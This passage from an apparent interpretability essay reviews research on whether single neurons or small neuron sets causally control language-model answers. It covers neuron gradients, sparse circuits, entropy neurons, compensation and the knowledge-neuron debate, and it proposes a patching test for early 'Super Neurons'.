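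The same interventions work on residual coordinates such as the Super Neurons, but a coordinate set to zero after layer 1 doesn't stay at zero, because later layers add to it.

### Typical neurons have tiny effects

Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, measured a quantity similar to $g$ for randomly chosen neurons, using the probability of the correct answer instead of a logit difference. They tested seven models, ranging from BERT to Llama2-70B, on factual questions with one-token answers that the model got right. They shifted a neuron's activation by up to 10 in either direction, in steps of 0.2, and recorded the probability at each step.

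For shifts of up to 2, the probability usually changed roughly linearly with the shift. In Qwen2.5-7B, 65% of the neurons had a correlation of at least 0.95 between the shift and the change in probability, compared with 92% to 97% in the other six models. About half of the slopes were positive and half were negative.

Any smooth function looks straight over a short enough range, which is how Zhao and colleagues explain the result. The finding is mainly that 2 is a short range for one neuron among the 352,256 in Llama2-7B. The estimation errors they report suggest that a typical slope in that model is tiny, around two millionths of probability per unit of activation.

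Some of this smallness comes from measuring probabilities. If "Yes" and "No" share nearly all the probability and $p$ is the probability of "Yes", then

$$\frac{dp}{da} = p\,(1-p)\,g$$

When the model assigns "Yes" a probability of 99.9%, a neuron with $g = 0.1$ changes that probability by only 0.0001 per unit of activation. The same neuron would have 250 times that effect on a question where the probability was 50%. Measuring the effect on the logit difference instead avoids this problem.

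Measuring a slope by intervention takes about 100 runs of the model for each neuron on each question. The paper's faster method, NeurGrad, computes the ordinary gradient by backpropagation and multiplies it by the sign of the neuron's activation. Its estimates correlated with the measured slopes at above 0.99 in both BERT models and Llama2-70B, 0.81 in Llama2-7B, and 0.59 in the Qwen model.

The sign correction is puzzling, because the ordinary gradient is already the slope for a small increase in activation. Yet in the smaller BERT model, the ordinary gradient had a correlation of −0.89 with the measured slopes. This may be because a positive "shift" in the experiments moved activations away from zero, making negative ones more negative, though the paper doesn't describe it that way.

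The small effects add up to some extent. Zhao and colleagues shifted up to 4,096 randomly chosen neurons at once, each in the direction that should raise the correct answer's probability. The correlation between predicted and actual changes fell as they added neurons but stayed at 0.7 or above. In Llama2-7B, it took more than about a thousand neurons to change the output much.

They also used the slopes to classify questions in MCEval8K, a collection of 22 multiple-choice tasks with up to 8,000 questions each. For every neuron, they estimated how changing it would affect the probability of each option, then took a vote among the most reliable neurons. On PAWS, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, the vote was 81.5% accurate, compared with 52.4% for Llama2-7B's own answers. A version based on activations, like the one for finding skill neurons, was 82.5% accurate. On commonsense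 questions, the slopes did slightly better than the activations, at 63.9% against 61.3%.

These classifiers use gradients but are still probes, so they don't show that changing the selected neurons would correct the model's mistakes. One supporting result is also nearly automatic. On PAWS, 97% of neurons had slopes of opposite sign for "yes" and "no", and the two slopes had a correlation of −0.9996. If the two probabilities add up to almost 1, whatever raises one must lower the other by about the same amount.

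### How many neurons a choice depends on

Testing random neurons reveals little about the most influential ones. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of neurons, or "circuit", that could control a model's choice. In their main test, Llama 3.1 8B had to choose between a singular and a plural verb, such as "is" or "are" after "The parents".

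They ranked neurons by how much each one's activation changed between the singular and plural versions of a sentence, multiplied by a gradient. Then they kept the top-ranked neurons, set all the other MLP neurons to their means, and measured the average logit difference $m$ between the two verb forms. The score is called faithfulness:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

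Here "nothing" means every neuron is set to its mean. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit alone preserves the model's whole preference for the right verb. A second score, completeness, measures how much of that preference remains when the circuit is ablated and everything else is kept. It should be close to 0.

About 100 neurons were enough to control the verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both measures. These counts treat the same neuron at two token positions as two neurons. Both are far more than one neuron, but a very small share of the roughly 459,000 MLP neurons the model has at each position.

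Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times as many units when they built circuits from the entries of each MLP's output vector as when they used MLP neurons. Those entries are added directly to the residual coordinates, so they resemble Super Neurons much more than MLP neurons do. Arora and colleagues think circuits of output entries need more units because the entries, unlike MLP neurons, lack privileged axes. A residual coordinate, even one that classifies well, is therefore a less promising place to look for a large effect than an MLP neuron.

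To locate such neurons, they traced the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" through the chat version of the same model, whose layers are numbered 0 to 31. They found 257 influential neurons, selected 23 with clear descriptions, and sorted those into six groups.

| Group | Layers containing its neurons |
|---|---|
| Dallas | 0, 5 |
| State | 0, 2, 4, 19, 21 |
| Capital | 3, 4, 13, 16, 19, 20 |
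| Texas | 6, 21 |
| Say a capital | 17, 21, 23 |
| Say Austin | 30, 31 |

The early neurons mostly respond to words in the question, while those that promote "Austin" are in the last two layers. Multiplying the activations in a group by a constant between −4 and 4 changed the model's top prediction for every group except "State".

The strongest single-neuron result came from layer 23, about three quarters of the way up the model. Arora and colleagues multiplied the activation of the most influential neuron in the "say a capital" group by values from 0 to 2, on 50 questions about different cities. In most cases, changing this one neuron's activation could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

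So a single neuron can flip an answer without an extreme intervention. But this neuron affects whether the model names a capital, which could be Austin or Sacramento. If the neuron's value is similar for both, no threshold on it can distinguish them. The neuron was also the top-ranked one in its group, so its effect is much larger than a typical neuron's.

An informal experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model, showed a similar contrast. Changing one layer-18 neuron moved the gap between "Austin" and competing words by about 0.1 to 0.15 logits. Changing as few as five well-chosen neurons in the last third of the layers could switch the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

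### A neuron that predicts but doesn't control

Neuron B in the invented example has a possible counterpart in GPT-2 Small. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh (2026) studied neuron 2123 in that model's last layer, along with seven other neurons that are active on most tokens. Neuron 2123 was active on 94.7% of tokens when none of the seven was active, and on 0.5% when all of them were. Removing the layer's whole MLP raised perplexity by 43.3% when none of the seven was active, and by 10.1% when all of them were.

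Neuron 2123 is therefore a good indicator of where the MLP is useful. But setting it to zero changed perplexity by less than 0.1%, and clamping it on had no measurable effect. Balogh compares it to a display that counts votes and concludes that no single neuron in the layer is a bottleneck.

That conclusion is broader than the test, which covered only one neuron. The pattern also didn't reappear in the larger GPT-2 models. Perplexity on Wikipedia text averages over all kinds of words, so it would hardly reflect the effect of a neuron that affected only answers to yes/no questions. A follow-up by Balogh (2026), *Darkness Visible*, zeroed groups of neurons in the same layer. Removing 20 neurons, including 2123, raised perplexity by 2.1%.

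Another explanation for the missing effect is that neuron 2123 is an "entropy neuron", a type that mainly changes how confident a model is. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, by Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, examines six of these neurons in GPT-2 Small, including 2123. Four of the other five are also among Balogh's 20.

Entropy neurons work through the rescaling step before the unembedding matrix. Their output vectors are long but point in directions that barely affect the unembedding matrix's output. A more active entropy neuron makes the final vector longer, and the rescaling step then shrinks everything else in it, including the part that separates "Yes" from "No". If $D$ is 2, "Yes" gets 88% of the probability that the two answers share. Doubling the vector's length halves $D$ to 1 and lowers that share to 73%, but the answer stays "Yes" however long the vector becomes.

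To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues set each neuron to its mean twice, once letting the rescaling factor change and once holding it at its original value. For random neurons, the effect was about the same both times. For some entropy neurons, holding the factor fixed removed most of the effect. They found entropy neurons in several model families, including Llama2-7B, where ablating them changed the model's confidence but rarely its top prediction.

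This could help explain why neuron 2123 seemed to do nothing. Lower confidence reduces loss on tokens the model would get wrong and increases it on tokens the model would get right, so these effects can cancel out in an average such as perplexity. Stolfo and colleagues averaged the absolute change in loss, which prevents this cancellation.

For a yes/no question, a change in $D$ is not enough to show that a unit affects the choice. Setting neuron A to its mean and making an entropy neuron more active both move $D$ towards zero. Patching in values from the opposite question can distinguish the two neurons, because it can push $D$ past zero for neuron A but not for the entropy neuron.

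Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. If "No" is more common than "Yes" in the training text, such a neuron shifts the model towards the same answer on every question, whatever the picture contains.

### Compensation and extreme values

When a researcher removes a unit, the layers above it receive a different input and may partly make up for the loss. The total effect of an intervention in layer $l$ is

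$$\Delta D_{\text{total}} = \Delta D_{\text{direct}} + \sum_{k>l} \Delta D_k$$

where $\Delta D_k$ comes from changes in what layer $k$ computes. Suppose that setting neuron A to its mean lowers $D$ by 0.8 directly, but a later neuron that is normally inactive responds to the weaker signal and adds 0.6. The total effect is only −0.2. To recover the direct effect, the researcher can hold all the later components at their original values while changing A.

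The direct effect of −0.8 measures A's contribution in a normal run, and the total effect of −0.2 measures the net change from removing A after the rest of the model compensates. Lieberum and colleagues found the same kind of gap between direct and total effects for Chinchilla's answer letters. Compensation, like redundant copies of a signal, can therefore hide a unit's normal contribution.

Clamping has the opposite weakness, because almost any unit can flip an answer if its value is extreme enough. A neuron with $g = 0.01$ can reverse a $D$ of 3 if its activation changes by more than 300. If its normal values lie between 3 and 7, this only shows what would happen at an activation the neuron never has. Even zero can be an abnormal value, as it is for neurons A and B, and Arora and colleagues mention this as a drawback of zero ablation. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, effects also became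 less linear as the shifts grew, so a result at an extreme value doesn't reliably predict the effect in the normal range.

A fairer measure is the largest effect that a unit's normal variation can produce. For neuron A, which varies from 3 to 7, that effect is 1.6 logits. For the neuron with $g = 0.01$ and the same range, it is 0.04 logits. Moving randomly chosen units by the same number of standard deviations would give a baseline for both.

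### The dispute over knowledge neurons

The best-known claim that a few neurons control an answer comes from Dai and colleagues, who proposed in 2022 that a fact such as "the capital of Canada is Ottawa" depends on a handful of "knowledge neurons", usually in a model's upper layers. Setting these neurons to zero made the correct answer less likely without affecting most other tokens.

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to grammar. They gave BERT sentences that needed "this", "that", "these" or "those" before a noun. The method found one neuron for the two singular words and another for the two plural ones, just as it finds neurons for facts. Suppressing these two neurons changed the words' probabilities.

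They argue that such neurons store patterns of word use instead of knowledge. They also found that changing knowledge neurons had only a limited effect on which word the model ranked first. For a yes/no question, this would be like lowering $D$ from 3 to 2, which reduces the probability of "Yes" from 95% to 88% but leaves the model's answer as "Yes".

The search itself accounts for some of the apparent localisation. As Niu and colleagues describe it, each neuron gets the score

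$$\alpha = a \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\gamma a)}{\partial a}\, d\gamma$$

where $P(\gamma a)$ is the probability of the correct word when the neuron's activation is $\gamma$ times its normal value $a$. The search keeps neurons with high scores on many of the prompts, and adjusts its cut-off until two to five neurons remain. A small number of neurons is therefore guaranteed.

The score also has a simple meaning. When only one neuron varies, the integral works out to

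$$\alpha = P(a) - P(0)$$

which is exactly how much the probability falls when that neuron is set to zero. So it is hardly surprising that zeroing neurons with high scores makes the correct word less likely on the prompts used to find them. The more informative tests are whether the effect carries over to other wordings and whether unrelated answers stay the same.

Balogh tried a version of the method on the last layer of GPT-2 Small, with 20 prompts, and got the opposite result. Zeroing the 20 top-scoring neurons for each prompt raised the correct word's probability by 8 percentage points on average. Many of the same neurons scored highly for nearly every prompt, including unrelated ones, so they can't each store a particular fact. Balogh interprets them as control points that push the model towards common function words.

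This doesn't refute the original claim about BERT, because it covers a single layer of a different model, and 20 neurons per prompt instead of a few shared across several wordings. The rise in probability is odd if all 20 neurons had positive scores, since zeroing any one of them should then lower it. Either the neurons interact strongly or the ranking ignored the sign of the score. Two of the neurons that appeared repeatedly are on Stolfo and colleagues' list of entropy neurons, so some of the increase may just be the model becoming more confident.

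The two sides mostly agree that changing a few neurons can change an answer's probability, but they disagree about what those neurons represent. The probability shifts alone can't settle that disagreement.

### Testing an early "yes" unit

Musacchio and colleagues didn't ablate, clamp or patch any Super Neurons. Their only evidence that early units may take part in the model's decision is that some of those units are accurate, and neurons A and B would be equally good evidence of that kind.

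A direct test could use pairs of photographs, one with a dog and one without, and ask the same question about each. The researcher would copy one first-layer coordinate at the last prompt position from one run into the other and record $\Delta D$. Copying randomly chosen coordinates with similar variance would provide a baseline.

Copying the whole first-layer vector at that position would also help. If replacing all 4,096 coordinates barely changed $D$, a large effect from any one of them would be very unlikely. This may well happen, since copying the entire last-position vector in Olmo did not change the chosen letter before layer 24 of 32.

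If the first-layer Super Neurons came from the decode step, changing them there could affect only the words after "Yes" or "No". The test would then show no effect on the answer even if the later layers used them.

An early unit could also pass a causal test without carrying the answer. Suppose a first-layer neuron is active at the word "dog" in the question, much as the "Dallas" neurons respond to a city's name. Setting it to zero might prevent the model from identifying which object to look for, which could change $D$ a lot. But the neuron has the same value whether or not the photograph contains a dog, so a threshold on it would give the correct answer only half the time.
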